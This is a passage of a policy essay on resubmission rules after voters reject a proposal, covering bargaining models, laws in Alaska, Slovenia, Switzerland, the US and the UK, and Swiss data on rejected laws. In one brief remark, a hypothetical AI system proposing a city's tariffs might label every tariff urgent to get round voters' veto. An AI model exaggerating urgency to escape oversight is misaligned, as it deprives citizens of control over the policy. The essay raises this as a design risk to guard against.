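In theory, boards should have made larger cuts than they did. Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 model of uncertain turnout assumes that voters judge each proposal without thinking about the next one. A proposer with several attempts should then ask for a high amount first, in case many people who want higher spending turn out, and lower it after each defeat.

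If turnout varies independently from vote to vote, the earlier example of uncertain turnout, with a median between 80 and 120 and a reversion point of 60, shows how much the extra attempts are worth.

| Votes allowed | Best proposals, in order | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 105 |
| 2 | 143, 120 | 123 |
| 3 | 151, 143, 120 | 133 |
| 6 | 162, 160, 156, 151, 143, 120 | 149 |

Each extra attempt raises the opening proposal, because the proposer can try again after a defeat. With six votes, the average budget is about 50% above the typical median voter's ideal of 100. The example leaves out the cost of holding votes and any harm from delay, both of which would restrain the proposer.

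Voters who do think about the next proposal can make the proposer's extra attempts less valuable. If the median voter wants a budget of 100 and the reversion point is 60, she prefers 130 to a permanent rejection. But if she expects an offer of 110 in the spring, she has good reason to reject 130 now. More people may therefore vote No when they know the proposal can return, including some who find it acceptable.

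*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who doesn't know what the voter wants and can keep making offers indefinitely. If both sides are patient, the proposer may start with a demanding offer, concede quickly and give the voter roughly her ideal policy. Economists know this pattern from Ronald Coase's work on sellers whose customers wait for the price to fall.

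A patient proposer can also do much better than that by making a low offer first. Suppose the median voter's ideal is either 100 or 120, the reversion point is 60, and the proposer wants 160. A voter who wants 100 will accept at most 140. A voter who wants 120 would accept 160 if she expected no better offer, but she will reject it if she expects an offer of 140 next.

The proposer therefore begins with an offer just below 80. A voter who wants 100 accepts it because she expects every later offer to be 160. A voter who wants 120 rejects it, which reveals that she would accept 160, so the proposer offers that next. Ali and colleagues call this strategy "leapfrogging". In this example, it benefits the proposer if the proposer is more than 75 per cent sure that the voter wants 120.

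A second proposal higher than the first is therefore not necessarily a mistake. But leapfrogging doesn't seem to explain what happened in Oregon, where only three boards raised their proposals, all slightly.

In *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, Rosenthal and Zame (2022) allow only two votes and assume that voters foresee the second. The proposer never does worse with two attempts than with one, although the voters' foresight sometimes removes the whole advantage of a second attempt. Voters may also gain, because their interests and the proposer's are not directly opposed. Ali and colleagues find that a proposer with unlimited attempts can do worse than one with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

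A cap on attempts helps voters by making their last No final, but it also means they can't reject the last proposal in the hope of a better one. The proposer can then get up to 2*m* − *q*, just as if there had been only one vote.

### What existing laws allow

Alaska does very little to stop a rejected law from returning. Under the Alaska Legislature's *Constitution of the State of Alaska*, as it stood in 2003, an act that voters reject becomes void 30 days after officials certify the result. The article on referendums doesn't stop the legislature from passing the same act again, so a No vote only guarantees a delay, and nobody has to judge whether the new act is the same as the old one. Opponents who wanted another vote would have to collect signatures again, enough to equal a tenth of the number of people who voted in the last general election. For a measure on the November 2002 ballot,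 that was 28,783 signatures.

Laws that Alaskans initiate themselves get more protection. The legislature can't repeal them for two years, although it can amend them at any time. The constitution does have a test of sameness here, because a citizens' petition is void if "substantially the same measure" becomes law before the vote. The article doesn't specify who applies the test. Since the two-year protection covers only citizen-initiated laws, legislators who dislike a petition may do better to pass a near copy of it than to let voters decide on it.

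The Venice Commission's 2022 referendum code, published by the Council of Europe, closes the gap that Alaska leaves. After a binding referendum, parliament may not adopt the rejected text without another referendum "for a certain period of time", which the explanatory notes describe as up to the end of the parliamentary term. Parliament may still hold another referendum on it during that period, unless national law adopts the code's option to bar new referendum requests on the same issue. A No vote therefore delays a proposal by a few years at most. The code recommends that an impartial body review the validity of texts before a vote, but it doesn't assign anyone to compare a new text with a rejected one.

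The earlier version of the Venice Commission's *Code of Good Practice on Referendums* also had a clause on a "similar new text". If parliament had passed a law and voters had rejected it in a referendum that citizens demanded, a similar law would go to a referendum only if somebody requested one again. The 2022 list of rules omits this clause. Neither version of the code is binding. *Promoting the revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (Meirelles, 2024) proposed that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly invite national parliaments to take the code into account when revising their own rules.

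Slovenia has a fixed waiting period for rejected proposals. On 23 November 2025 its voters rejected an assisted dying law that parliament had passed in July. JURIST's *Slovenia rejects assisted dying law in referendum* (2025) reports that parliament cannot vote on a bill on the same issue for 12 months. Parliament may consider a new version after that, according to EWTN News (2025).

This restriction covers the whole issue, so rewriting the bill doesn't avoid it. Somebody still has to decide what the issue includes, for example whether it would cover a bill on palliative sedation. A year is a short delay for most laws, but not for people who are terminally ill. Supporters of the law can argue that some of these patients permanently lost the choice, while opponents regard the delay as protection.

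Italy's limit, as lawyers usually describe it, applies to citizens who want to repeal a law. If a vote goes against them, they must wait five years before requesting another on the same law, and a national court checks such requests. At a 4 per cent discount rate, a loss that lasts five years is about 18 per cent as large as a permanent one. Italy's waiting period protects the existing law, whereas Slovenia's protects the voters' veto of a new one.

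The US Congressional Review Act comes nearest to making a rejection permanent. It lets Congress, rather than citizens, veto rules written by federal agencies. Once Congress has rejected a rule, the agency may not issue another "in substantially the same form" (Hart-Curran, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, 2026). According to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026), this prohibition has no time limit and ends only if Congress specifically authorises a new rule.

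The prohibition is also easier to impose than to lift. With the support of the House and the president, a simple majority of the Senate can end a policy by rejecting it. A bill to bring the policy back would usually need 60 of the 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, a way of blocking a bill by prolonging debate.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't define "substantially the same" and bars courts from reviewing decisions made under it. The agency presumably has to judge first whether a new rule is too similar, and Congress can then reject that rule too, so a cautious agency may not try. Congress had struck down 17 rules by the end of 2018, and the Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress* lists only two that agencies had reissued by January 2021. But the prohibition may not be the main reason so few returned, because the administration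 in office may not have wanted many of the others back.

A rule that blocks any proposal "substantially the same" as a rejected one is probably too strict for a citizen veto. The second Swiss law on electronic identity dealt with the same subject as the rejected one, and a broad reading of the rule might have kept it off the ballot. The city would need a narrower test, and somebody other than the proposer would have to apply it before the campaign starts. This could be a court or the independent committee that estimates the cost of a No vote.

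### Voter fatigue

A proposer who may return without limit can also win because opponents get tired. Suppose 55 people oppose a tariff and 45 support it. Nobody changes their mind, but after each vote a tenth of the remaining opponents stop voting. The tariff loses the first vote by 55 to 45 and the second by about 50 to 45, then narrowly passes on the third.

The Oregon evidence doesn't support this fear. Ladha and colleagues report that in a much larger sample of school votes, turnout was systematically higher when a budget finally passed than at the first attempt. But a possible school closure gave parents a strong reason to keep voting, and in the 1971 sample nobody had to vote more than four times. Voting on a water tariff every spring while the old charge stayed in force would involve no such emergency, and turnout might well fall.

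Fatigue is more dangerous when rejecting a proposal requires a minimum number of No votes. In Slovenia, No votes must come from at least 20 per cent of eligible voters. Euronews (2025) put turnout at nearly 41 per cent, so about 22 per cent of eligible voters voted No. If a tenth of those No voters had stayed at home, the law would have survived even though a majority of those voting still opposed it.

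Opponents may also have to collect signatures to force each new vote. In Slovenia they had collected more than 40,000, and volunteers can't easily do that every year. A proposer with paid staff can keep resubmitting for longer, and one that uses AI to write redrafts may need very little effort. The city could reduce this imbalance by holding an automatic vote whenever a rejected policy returns, so that opponents don't have to collect signatures again.

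It could also make each waiting period longer than the last, for example one year after the first No, two after the second and four after the third. A policy that passed on the fourth vote would then take effect seven years late, at a cost of 600 if it was worth 100 a year. A proposer who cared about the policy would have a strong reason to offer something acceptable sooner. But if the policy was good all along, the city would bear that cost too, so the longer waits should apply only to drafts that the independent committee finds substantially unchanged.

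## Estimating how long a rejection delays a policy

Even if the law lets a rejected policy return at once, it may take years to come back, or never come back. The best guide to the delay is what happened after earlier rejections.

### How to make the estimate

The first step is to list every proposal that voters rejected in a chosen period, including obscure ones. The second is to look for a successor to each, meaning a later law that does the main thing the rejected proposal would have done. The third is to record when each successor got final approval and how it differed from the original. A proposal without a successor stays on the list, along with the time since the vote.

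Starting from well-known policies that failed once and later passed underestimates the delay, though it is easier. Suppose voters reject ten laws, of which five pass after two years and five never return. Someone who looks only at the five that passed will conclude that a rejection delays a law by two years, although the other five never pass.

Recent rejections also make the average delay look too short, because only the quickest successors have had time to appear. Swiss voters rejected four laws between September 2020 and June 2021. By the end of 2022, two had successors, after an average of 1.6 years. The other two took longer, which raised the average to 2.6 years.

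The estimated delay also depends on which dates are compared. Swiss voters rejected a pension reform in September 2017 and approved its successor in September 2022, five years later. But the first reform would have taken effect in January 2018 and the second did so in January 2024, a delay of six years. The gap between start dates better measures what people lost, but the gap between votes is easier to find because planned start dates are often vague.

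### Swiss laws rejected since 2015

Swissvotes' *Dataset* is a free, downloadable list of Switzerland's national votes, which is enough for the first step. It is less useful for finding successors, because parliament passed three of the successors in the table below without a popular vote. Someone who searched only the vote results would think those three policies had never returned.

From 2015 to 2021, parliament passed 402 acts that were open to an optional referendum (summed from yearly figures in Bühlmann 2024, *Ergriffene Referenden von Jahr zu Jahr (seit 2012)*). Voters decided on 24 such acts in those years and rejected six. They rejected seven more between February 2022 and November 2024, and none in the next two years. The table lists all 13 rejected acts, with most of the vote shares taken from Swissvotes.

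| Rejected law | Yes share | Successor's approval | Delay | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax, February 2017 | 40.9% | May 2019, 66.4% Yes | 2 years 3 months | Fewer tax breaks, more money for state pensions |
| Pensions, September 2017 | 47.3% | September 2022, 50.55% Yes | 5 years | No general pension increase, occupational pensions left out |
| Tax deductions for children, September 2020 | 36.8% | October 2021, no vote | 1 year | Only the deduction for childcare costs |
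| Hunting, September 2020 | 48.1% | December 2022, no vote | 2 years 3 months | Limited mainly to wolves |
| Electronic identity, March 2021 | 35.6% | September 2025, 50.39% Yes | 4 years 7 months | Issued by the state instead of companies |
| CO2 emissions, June 2021 | 48.4% | March 2024, no vote | 2 years 9 months | No higher fuel charges or air-ticket tax |
| Stamp duty on new share capital, February 2022 | 37.3% | None known | 4 years 9 months so far | |
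| Media subsidies, February 2022 | 45.4% | None known | 4 years 9 months so far | |
| Withholding tax on bond interest, September 2022 | 48.0% | None known | 4 years 2 months so far | |
| Occupational pensions, September 2024 | 32.9% | None known | 2 years 2 months so far | |
| Motorways and two tenancy laws, November 2024 | 46.2% to 48.4% | None known | 2 years so far | |

"None known" is a weaker claim than "never returned". For example, members of parliament have put parts of the media package into separate bills, which might count as successors under a broad definition.

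The table leaves out constitutional amendments, which always go to a vote. The latest to fail was a rise in value-added tax to help pay for an extra yearly pension payment. Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export* (2026) reports that 55.2 per cent voted against it on 29 November 2026. Pensioners keep the payment, which costs more than 4 billion francs a year, and parliament has to find the money elsewhere. It is much too early to tell whether the vote delayed the tax rise or ended it permanently.

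All six laws that failed by the end of 2021 have successors, which took three years on average. This fits the remark by Bühlmann, a political scientist at the University of Bern, in Swissinfo's *How digital civil society helped shape the Swiss e-ID* that "most rejected referendums lead to a new start". But a new start may fail too. The 2017 pension reform covered both state and occupational pensions, and parliament brought the two parts back separately. The state part passed in 2022. Voters rejected the occupational part in 2024 by about two to one, and it still hasn't passed nine years after the original rejection.

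If none of the last seven laws has a successor, six rejections out of 13, or 46 per cent, have become delays so far. But that figure does not account for a motorway plan from 2024 having had less time to return than a tax reform from 2017. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients joined a trial only recently. They often use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each patient only for as long as researchers have observed them. Applied to the 13 laws, it gives a 42 per cent chance of a successor within three years and 57 per cent within five.

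The first six laws all returned after being rejected, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If only two thirds of rejected laws ever returned, there would still be a 9 per cent chance that all six would. Four of the six also failed within nine months of one another, during a period when government bills failed unusually often. *CO2 law rejected because of strong mobilisation*, an analysis by the Swiss polling institute gfs.bern, found that 40 per cent of government bills failed between the 2020 lockdown and June 2021, compared with an average of 25 per cent since 2000.

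### What parliament changed

The shortest delay followed one of the heaviest defeats, that of the law on tax deductions for children. The law combined a larger deduction for childcare costs with a larger general deduction, which opponents attacked as a gift to rich families. Parliament dropped the larger general deduction and passed the childcare deduction a year later. A policy can return quickly if the part people dislike is easy to remove.

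The corporate tax reform needed more work. VOTO, a Swiss research project that surveys voters after national votes, interviewed 1,512 people about it. Among No voters, 36 per cent thought the reform would benefit only big companies. About a third complained that they had too little information and said they had voted No because they were in doubt. The successor reform gave companies fewer tax breaks and added about 2 billion francs a year for state pensions, and two thirds of voters approved it. The pension money had little to do with company taxes, so it's hard to tell how much of the new support came from a better tax law and how much from adding something popular.

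Parliament may also misread a No. The rejected CO2 Act would have raised charges on fuel and introduced a tax on airline tickets, according to Euronews' *Swiss reject tax hike to cut carbon emissions and synthetic pesticide ban* (2021). Its successor left out both measures. But gfs.bern found that the No was strongest where turnout was furthest above its usual level, and suggests that two farming proposals on the same day's ballot had brought out rural voters, who then also voted against the CO2 Act. If so, the same taxes might have passed on a different Sunday, and parliament gave them up unnecessarily. Bühlmann says the Greens probably don't consider the new act better than the old one.

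Several of the old CO2 Act's measures were also due to expire at the end of 2021. Parliament extended them that December, so the policy voters had kept stayed in place until its successor took effect. Without the extension, what looked like an old-law rule would have worked partly as an expiry rule. Such a stopgap should be recorded, but not as the successor policy.

A rejected law can also return unchanged. Kley and Seferovic (2013), in *Die Korrektur von negativen Volksentscheiden*, describe how five young farmers collected over 80,000 signatures against a law that would have allowed summer time in Switzerland. Voters rejected it in May 1978, with 52.1 per cent against. Three border cantons then asked for it again, and in November 1979 the government sent parliament the same text. Nobody forced a second vote, and Switzerland has used summer time since 1981.

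The length of the delay is even more misleading in an older case from the same study. In December 1940, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters rejected compulsory pre-military training for young people. Exactly a year later, the government introduced pre-military training by decree, using its wartime emergency powers. Measured only in years, this was one of the shortest delays in Swiss history. An estimate therefore needs to record how long the successor took, who approved it and what had changed.

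### Whether the delay improved the identity law

An electronic identity, or e-ID, lets people prove online who they are. Three days after voters rejected one that private companies would have issued, members of parliament from all political camps proposed a state e-ID that would use as little personal data as possible and avoid storing it centrally.

The law's opponents helped write the new version. Erik Schönenberger of the Digital Society, an association that had campaigned for a No, told Swissinfo: "On Sunday we were still fighting each other – from Monday we sat together." The government consulted critics in autumn 2021, before it had a draft, and the public on the draft in June 2022. The Digital Society still objected that companies might learn more about people than they needed to. Under the final design, an online shop that sells alcohol can confirm that a customer is old enough without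 learning the customer's name or exact age. The e-ID is voluntary and free to use, according to the Swiss government's *e-ID Act*.

Preparing the draft took about 16 of the 55 months between the two votes, the consultation and parliamentary process took 30, and the second referendum took nine. A shorter waiting period would not have reduced the delay, because none of the delay came from a waiting period.

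Moving the system from companies to the state answered the main objection, and the Digital Society supported the new law after opposing the first. The Pirate Party, which had also taken part in the consultation, opposed both. Support rose by almost 15 percentage points to 50.39 per cent, and the law passed (Swiss government, *e-ID law approved at the ballot box*, 2025).

Counting the seven months beyond four years, the yearly improvement needed to make up for the delay rises from 17 to about 20 per cent. Vote shares don't show whether the second version is that much better. A voter who didn't want private companies to control proof of identity would probably say it is, but one who just wanted to deal with the authorities online has been waiting more than four years and still can't.

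The narrow win led to further concessions. Biometric Update's *Swiss e-ID delayed to December, renewed focus on security and trustworthiness* reports that companies will have to state in a public register why they want people's data, and that the e-ID app will warn users about companies that haven't registered or that ask for too much. Biometric Update's *Why Switzerland postponed the rollout of its digital ID* reports that the federal auditors criticised the lack of any plan to check whether the companies' reasons are legitimate, and found that the design for encrypting users' data was unfinished.

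The government had planned to launch the e-ID in summer 2026, then moved the date to December. In June it postponed the launch again without naming a new date, partly because advances in AI had made it harder to issue the e-ID securely online, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss e-ID delayed to beef up security*. By October, Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026) had reported on a proposal to launch a simpler version first. The 2021 No vote didn't cause all of this delay, since the first version might have run into technical trouble too.

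### Rejections in other countries

Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, in June 1992, with 50.7 per cent against. They approved it in May 1993, with 56.7 per cent in favour. The treaty's text hadn't changed, but the other member states had agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defence, parts of police and justice cooperation, and EU citizenship. These were real concessions, since Denmark still has its own currency and joined the common defence policy only after another referendum in 2022.

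On two occasions, Ireland rejected an EU treaty and then approved it about 16 months later. Voters turned down the Treaty of Nice, for example, by 54 to 46 per cent in June 2001 and accepted it by 63 to 37 in October 2002. Between the votes, Ireland obtained a declaration on its military neutrality and added a ban on joining a common EU defence to the constitutional amendment on the ballot. No votes rose only from about 529,000 to 535,000, while Yes votes doubled from about 453,000 to 906,000. The second result therefore owed more to people who had stayed at home the first time than to opponents who had changed their minds, much as in the Michigan school district.

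Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Lisbon in June 2008, with 53 per cent against, and approved it in October 2009, with 67 per cent in favour. Between the votes, Ireland received guarantees on taxation, neutrality and abortion, and a promise that every country would keep a member of the European Commission. It also went through a banking crisis, which made many voters more anxious to stay close to the EU. We can't separate the effect of the guarantees from that of the crisis using the vote shares.

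In all three cases a No kept the existing treaties in force, as under an old-law rule. But none of the new treaties could take effect until every member state had ratified it. One country's No therefore held up all the others, and their governments pressed for a quick solution, a pressure that is absent when Swiss voters reject a law on hunting.

Colombia had an even stronger reason to hurry. In October 2016 its voters rejected a peace agreement between the government and the FARC, a guerrilla army, by 50.2 to 49.8 per cent. Neither side wanted to go back to war, so they kept the ceasefire and signed a revised agreement within eight weeks. The new version required the FARC to hand over its assets to compensate victims and set tighter limits on the special courts that would try war crimes. It still allowed FARC leaders to hold political office, which many opponents had wanted to prevent. The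 government then asked Congress to approve it instead of holding a second referendum, although after such a close result the changes might well have won over a majority of voters.

Chile made more far-reaching changes and still has its old constitution. In 2020, 78 per cent of voters asked for a new one to replace the 1980 constitution, which dates from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. An assembly dominated by the left wrote the first draft, and 62 per cent rejected it in September 2022. A council dominated by the right wrote the second, and 56 per cent rejected it in December 2023. President Gabriel Boric announced that he would not start a third attempt. Replacing the proposer didn't help because both drafts were too far from the median voter, in opposite directions.

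### How far the figures can be generalised

Four of these six foreign rejections led to an approved successor. That ratio can't be used to estimate how often rejected proposals later pass, because people remember the Danish and Irish votes largely for their second round. Norway rejected membership of the European Community in 1972 and of the EU in 1994, and has never joined. Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000 and Swedish voters in 2003, and neither country has voted on it again.

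The Swiss figures are the better starting point because they come from a complete list. However, they describe a country with a permanent parliament that usually still wants the policy after voters reject it. American municipalities that narrowly lost a vote on land conservation did much worse. According to Gill and colleagues, only just over a quarter passed another measure within five years.

The fictional city has no record of its own, so it should work with a range. If a policy is worth 100 a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent, a three-year delay costs 278. If all 13 Swiss laws had that delay, 278 would also be the average cost of a rejection. If the last seven never returned, the average would be about 1,474. If the city would choose the same reversion rule at both figures, it doesn't need a better estimate. Otherwise, somebody will have to trace what became of each of the seven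 laws.

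## Limiting a veto to delay or requiring an alternative

Most of the resubmission rules described earlier give voters an absolute veto, because a proposal they keep rejecting never becomes law. A city that wants to lose fewer good policies could give its citizens a weaker veto. A No vote might delay a policy for only a year, take place when the policy is already in force, or count only if voters propose an alternative. The AI system could also put several drafts to the vote at once, so that fewer voters have a reason to vote No.

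### The House of Lords

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, blocked the government's budget in 1909. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* explains that a 1911 law ended the chamber's power over taxes and spending, and that it has since been able only to delay most other bills passed by the elected House of Commons.

Under the *Parliament Act 1911*, as amended in 1949, a bill becomes law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passes it in two successive sessions and the Lords reject it both times. The bill must be the same each time, and the Commons must send it to the Lords at least a month before the session ends. Sessions usually last about a year. At least a year must also separate the first Commons debate on the bill's principles from the final Commons vote in the second session. England and Fox (2026) point out in *The assisted dying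 bill* that the Lords can reject a bill without voting it down, because letting it run out of time also counts as a rejection.

The year starts before the Lords have seen the bill. The Institute for Government puts the shortest possible delay at 13 months, but if the bill spends the first five of those months in the Commons, it can become law eight months after reaching the Lords.

The original rule required three sessions. According to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), a Labour government that feared for its nationalisation programme cut this to two in 1949, using the 1911 procedure to override the Lords. UK Parliament records that the Lords rejected the change in June 1948 and again in September. The dates are close because the government called a short extra session that autumn to reach the required number. A city that copied this design should count the delay in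 months rather than sessions, and should forbid using the override to change the veto itself. The British act protects only the five-year limit on the life of a parliament in this way.

Seven laws have passed without the Lords' consent. Two of them, in 1914, provided for an Irish parliament and ended the official status of the Anglican church in Wales. The third was the 1949 change. The other four allowed trials for Nazi war crimes (1991), introduced party lists for European elections (1999), gave gay men the same age of consent as everyone else (2000) and banned hunting foxes with dogs (2004). The Irish parliament never met, because the government suspended the act during the First World War and Parliament replaced it in 1920.

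### What the Lords gain from delay

The Lords' influence on other laws is harder to see. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised British employees full protection against unfair dismissal from their first day in a job, instead of after two years. The BBC's *Labour ditches day-one protection from unfair dismissal in U-turn* reports that the government settled for a six-month qualifying period after two votes in the Lords. The official reason was to break the deadlock and let the bill progress, according to BCLP's *The end of day-one unfair dismissal rights* (2025), a law firm's note. The Lords accepted the last disputed point, on the cap on compensation, on 16 December, according to Baker McKenzie (2025).

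The government could have tried to force its original text through in the next session. But the Lords were holding up the whole bill, so waiting would have delayed every other reform in it for the sake of one clause. The compromise still removed 18 of the 24 months the government wanted to cut.

Such concessions are common. *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* found that in the years after the chamber's 1999 reform, governments substantially accepted many of their defeats there, often on key policies. The Hansard Society believes that the Lords also often back down in the first session because they know the Commons can override them, but that nobody can estimate how often. UK Parliament lists three further bills that the Lords agreed to after the Commons brought them back for a second session: a Scottish temperance bill in 1913 and two bills of the 1970s, on trade unions and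 on the aircraft and shipbuilding industries.

A delay can also end a policy. In June 2025 the Commons passed a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales end their lives with medical help. Members of the Lords proposed more than 1,200 amendments, and seven people proposed or supported over 800 of them, according to LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying*. The bill ran out of time in April 2026. Supporters reintroduced an identical text so that the Lords couldn't stop it twice. On 11 September the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270, according to The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*.

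The need for an identical text may have contributed. If the Commons had rewritten the bill, it would have lost the power to override the Lords. It could have sent separate "suggested amendments" with the old text, but these take effect only if the Lords agree. England and Fox found that the Commons had formally proposed such amendments only twice since 1911, and that the Lords had never accepted one. MPs who liked the policy but wanted a safer version therefore had little chance of getting one this way. Other explanations are possible, since the bill's majority had already fallen from 55 to 23 in 2025 and opponents had had another year to make their case.

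An identical-text rule is the opposite of a rule that requires each redraft to make real concessions. It stops the proposer from adding provisions that nobody has examined, but it also discourages improvements. The city could reduce this problem by allowing changes that move the charge towards the old law, since a voter who rejected 3 francs as too high has little reason to object to 2.60.

### Laws that take effect before the vote

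Switzerland reverses the usual order for urgent laws, which take effect before voters can veto them. Under Article 165 of the Federal Constitution, a majority of all members of each chamber can declare an act urgent and bring it into force immediately, but the act must have an end date. If it is to last more than a year, opponents can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures, as usual. The act then lapses one year after parliament adopted it unless voters have approved it by then. Parliament may not renew an urgent act that voters have refused.

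Voters imposed this check on parliament in September 1949, when a popular initiative passed with 50.7 per cent of the vote. The initiative aimed to stop parliament from declaring laws urgent to avoid referendums, as it had often done in the 1930s.

The best-known recent case is the Covid-19 Act of 25 September 2020, which covered emergency powers and financial help for businesses. Opponents forced a vote on it in June 2021, and 60 per cent voted Yes. If the opponents had won, the act would have lapsed that September. About 62 per cent approved later amendments in votes in November 2021 and June 2023. Voters had already lived with the measures for months, which may have helped the Yes side if the Venice Commission is right that people are more likely to oppose a law before they have seen it in effect.

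If the city's 3-franc tariff took effect at once and voters approved it a year later, the city would lose nothing through delay. If the tariff was harmful and cost the city 100 a year, voters could reject it after the first year and limit the loss to about 96 of 2,500. Provisional effect therefore gives voters nearly full protection against a bad policy that would otherwise be permanent, but none against a hose ban that ends before they vote. A later No vote also can't restore a valley flooded for a reservoir, so the city should exclude policies it can't undo from provisional effect.

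Provisional effect also gives the proposer a reason to exaggerate urgency. If the AI system could decide what was urgent, it might call every tariff urgent. In Switzerland, parliament decides. That didn't prevent abuse before 1949, but urgent acts now have a deadline that parliament can't extend without the voters' approval.

### Vetoes that carry an alternative

A constructive referendum lets opponents put their own version on the ballot next to the one they oppose. In the canton of Bern, 10,000 voters can demand this within three months. Voters then answer three questions: whether they accept the cantonal parliament's version, whether they accept the citizens' version, and which one they prefer if both win a majority.

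An alternative proposal would help the fictional city even under an expiry rule. If a No leaves the waterworks with no income, the five voters (with ideal charges of 1, 1.80, 2.20, 3 and 4 francs) approve 3 francs by four to one. If opponents add a proposal of 2.20 francs, it also beats having no tariff by four to one, and then beats 3 francs by three to two. The AI system no longer benefits from the threat of an empty budget, because voters can avoid one without accepting 3 francs.

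Citizens in Bern can propose an alternative to a law, but voters can still reject both. In 2011 voters accepted two versions of a vehicle tax, and the citizens' version, which cut the tax, won the third question by 363 votes. Several municipalities had already destroyed their ballot papers, so a proper recount was impossible, and the canton repeated the vote in 2012. The citizens' version won again. In 2019 voters rejected both a law that would have cut social assistance and its opponents' alternative, so the old law stayed in force.

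In 1995 centre-left parties launched an initiative to introduce the same right at the national level. Geiser explains in *Initiative calls for more choice for voters* that the initiative followed a vote on a pension reform that raised women's retirement age from 62 to 64. Voters had accepted the reform, but the parties argued that many people had voted against it only because of the retirement age. Under their plan, 50,000 signatures would have been enough to put a counter-proposal to the vote.

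Swiss voters rejected the initiative by two to one in September 2000. The main objections, according to Swissinfo's *Voters reject change to referendum system*, were that voters would find such ballots hard to understand and that parliament would find it harder to negotiate balanced solutions. The second objection is stronger. Suppose the city's left accepts a higher water charge in return for a rebate for poor households. If opponents can then offer the same charge without the rebate, and a majority prefers that, the left has made its concession for nothing and would have little reason to agree to the next compromise. A legislature that amends its own bills faces the same danger, but there the parties that made the deal can vote together to defend it.

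In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 set a stricter version for Congress. It created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which was to have 15 members and to limit spending on Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. If official projections showed Medicare spending per person growing faster than a target, the board would have to propose cuts. These would take effect automatically unless Congress passed other measures that saved at least as much. The board could not ration care, reduce benefits or raise premiums, so it would mostly have had to cut payments to care providers.

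This arrangement was never tested, because spending grew too slowly to trigger the cuts, no president appointed anyone to the board, and Congress abolished the board in February 2018. Members of both parties disliked it, partly because it gave unelected people a decision about a popular programme.

Under the same rule, the city's voters could reject the higher charge only if they found another source for the 20 million francs a year it would raise, such as a property tax. A voter who thinks the pipes can wait could not vote to delay replacing them. Opponents who disagree on the alternative would also lose. If 30 per cent want a property tax, 30 per cent want to close the swimming pools and 40 per cent want the higher charge, no alternative has a majority and the charge takes effect, although most voters oppose it. Requiring an alternative is therefore a much bigger restriction than allowing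 one. It makes most sense when the total is fixed, for instance when a court has ordered the city to replace the pipes.

### A choice among several drafts

The proposer may gain by offering the alternatives itself. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies a proposer who doesn't know what the voter wants. The proposer can commit to a menu of policies, and the voter then picks one or keeps the old law.

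Suppose the old charge is 2 francs, the AI system aims for 3, and the median voter's ideal is equally likely to be 2.20 or 3. A single proposal of 2.40 always passes. A single proposal of 3 passes half the time, so the charge averages 2.50, the best the system can do with one proposal. If it offers both 2.20 and 3, the voter gets exactly what she wants and the average rises to 2.60. Both sides gain because a voter who wants a small change no longer rejects change altogether. A menu of 2.40 and 3 would raise the average to 2.70, but a voter who wants 2.20 would be no better off than under the old law.

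How much choice a proposer should offer depends on what it thinks voters want. Kartik and colleagues show that it should offer every policy between the old one and its own ideal if voters are more likely to want small changes than large ones. It should also do this if it is risk-averse enough, because a wide menu makes a veto less likely. If it cares only about the average result and voters are more likely to want large changes, it should offer only its own ideal. In intermediate cases, the best menu often has a minimum, such as "any charge from 2.30 to 3 francs".

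They find that the more confident a proposer is that voters share its aims, the less choice it offers, because it worries less about a veto. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a well-meaning proposer, since a wide menu is a sign that the proposer fears losing.

Asking voters what they want and then drafting one proposal works less well than offering a menu. Voters have a reason to exaggerate their opposition to get a better offer, and the proposer knows this. Kartik and colleagues find that, under fairly general conditions, the proposer does better on average with the best menu than with such talks, and no voter does worse.

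Menus don't solve the problem of a harsh reversion point. If the old tariff has expired and the AI system knows that the median voter's ideal charge is at least 1.50 francs, it can offer 3 francs as the only option, and she will accept. The proposer also decides what to leave off the menu, so a voter who wants 1.80 francs won't find that option.

The model has one voter, so the city also needs a way for an electorate to choose. If each of the five voters had one vote for 2, 2.20 or 3 francs, 2.20 would come last with one vote, and the other two would tie with two votes each. Yet 2.20 would beat either of them three to two in a direct comparison. The ballot should therefore compare the drafts in pairs, as Bern does with its third question.

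### Whether a veto that only delays is still control

In the late summer of 1789, the French National Assembly debated what should happen if the king refused a law. Mirabeau wanted an absolute veto to protect against representatives who might become a new aristocracy. Sieyès opposed any veto, which he compared to a *lettre de cachet* (an order kings had used to imprison people without trial) aimed at the will of the whole nation. On 11 September the assembly chose a suspensive veto by 673 votes to 325. Its supporters described it as an appeal to the nation, because the king would have to give way if newly elected deputies still wanted the law.

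Under the French Constitution of 1791, the king's veto lasted until the next two legislatures had passed the same decree in the same terms. Each legislature sat for two years, so even the fastest override would take two to four years. Louis XVI vetoed decrees on émigrés and on priests who refused an oath of loyalty, and in June 1792, with France at war, he vetoed a camp of 20,000 soldiers near Paris. The camp was supposed to defend the city that summer, so a two-year delay had the same effect as a permanent veto. Crowds invaded his palace that June, and the monarchy fell in August, before any of the delays had run out.

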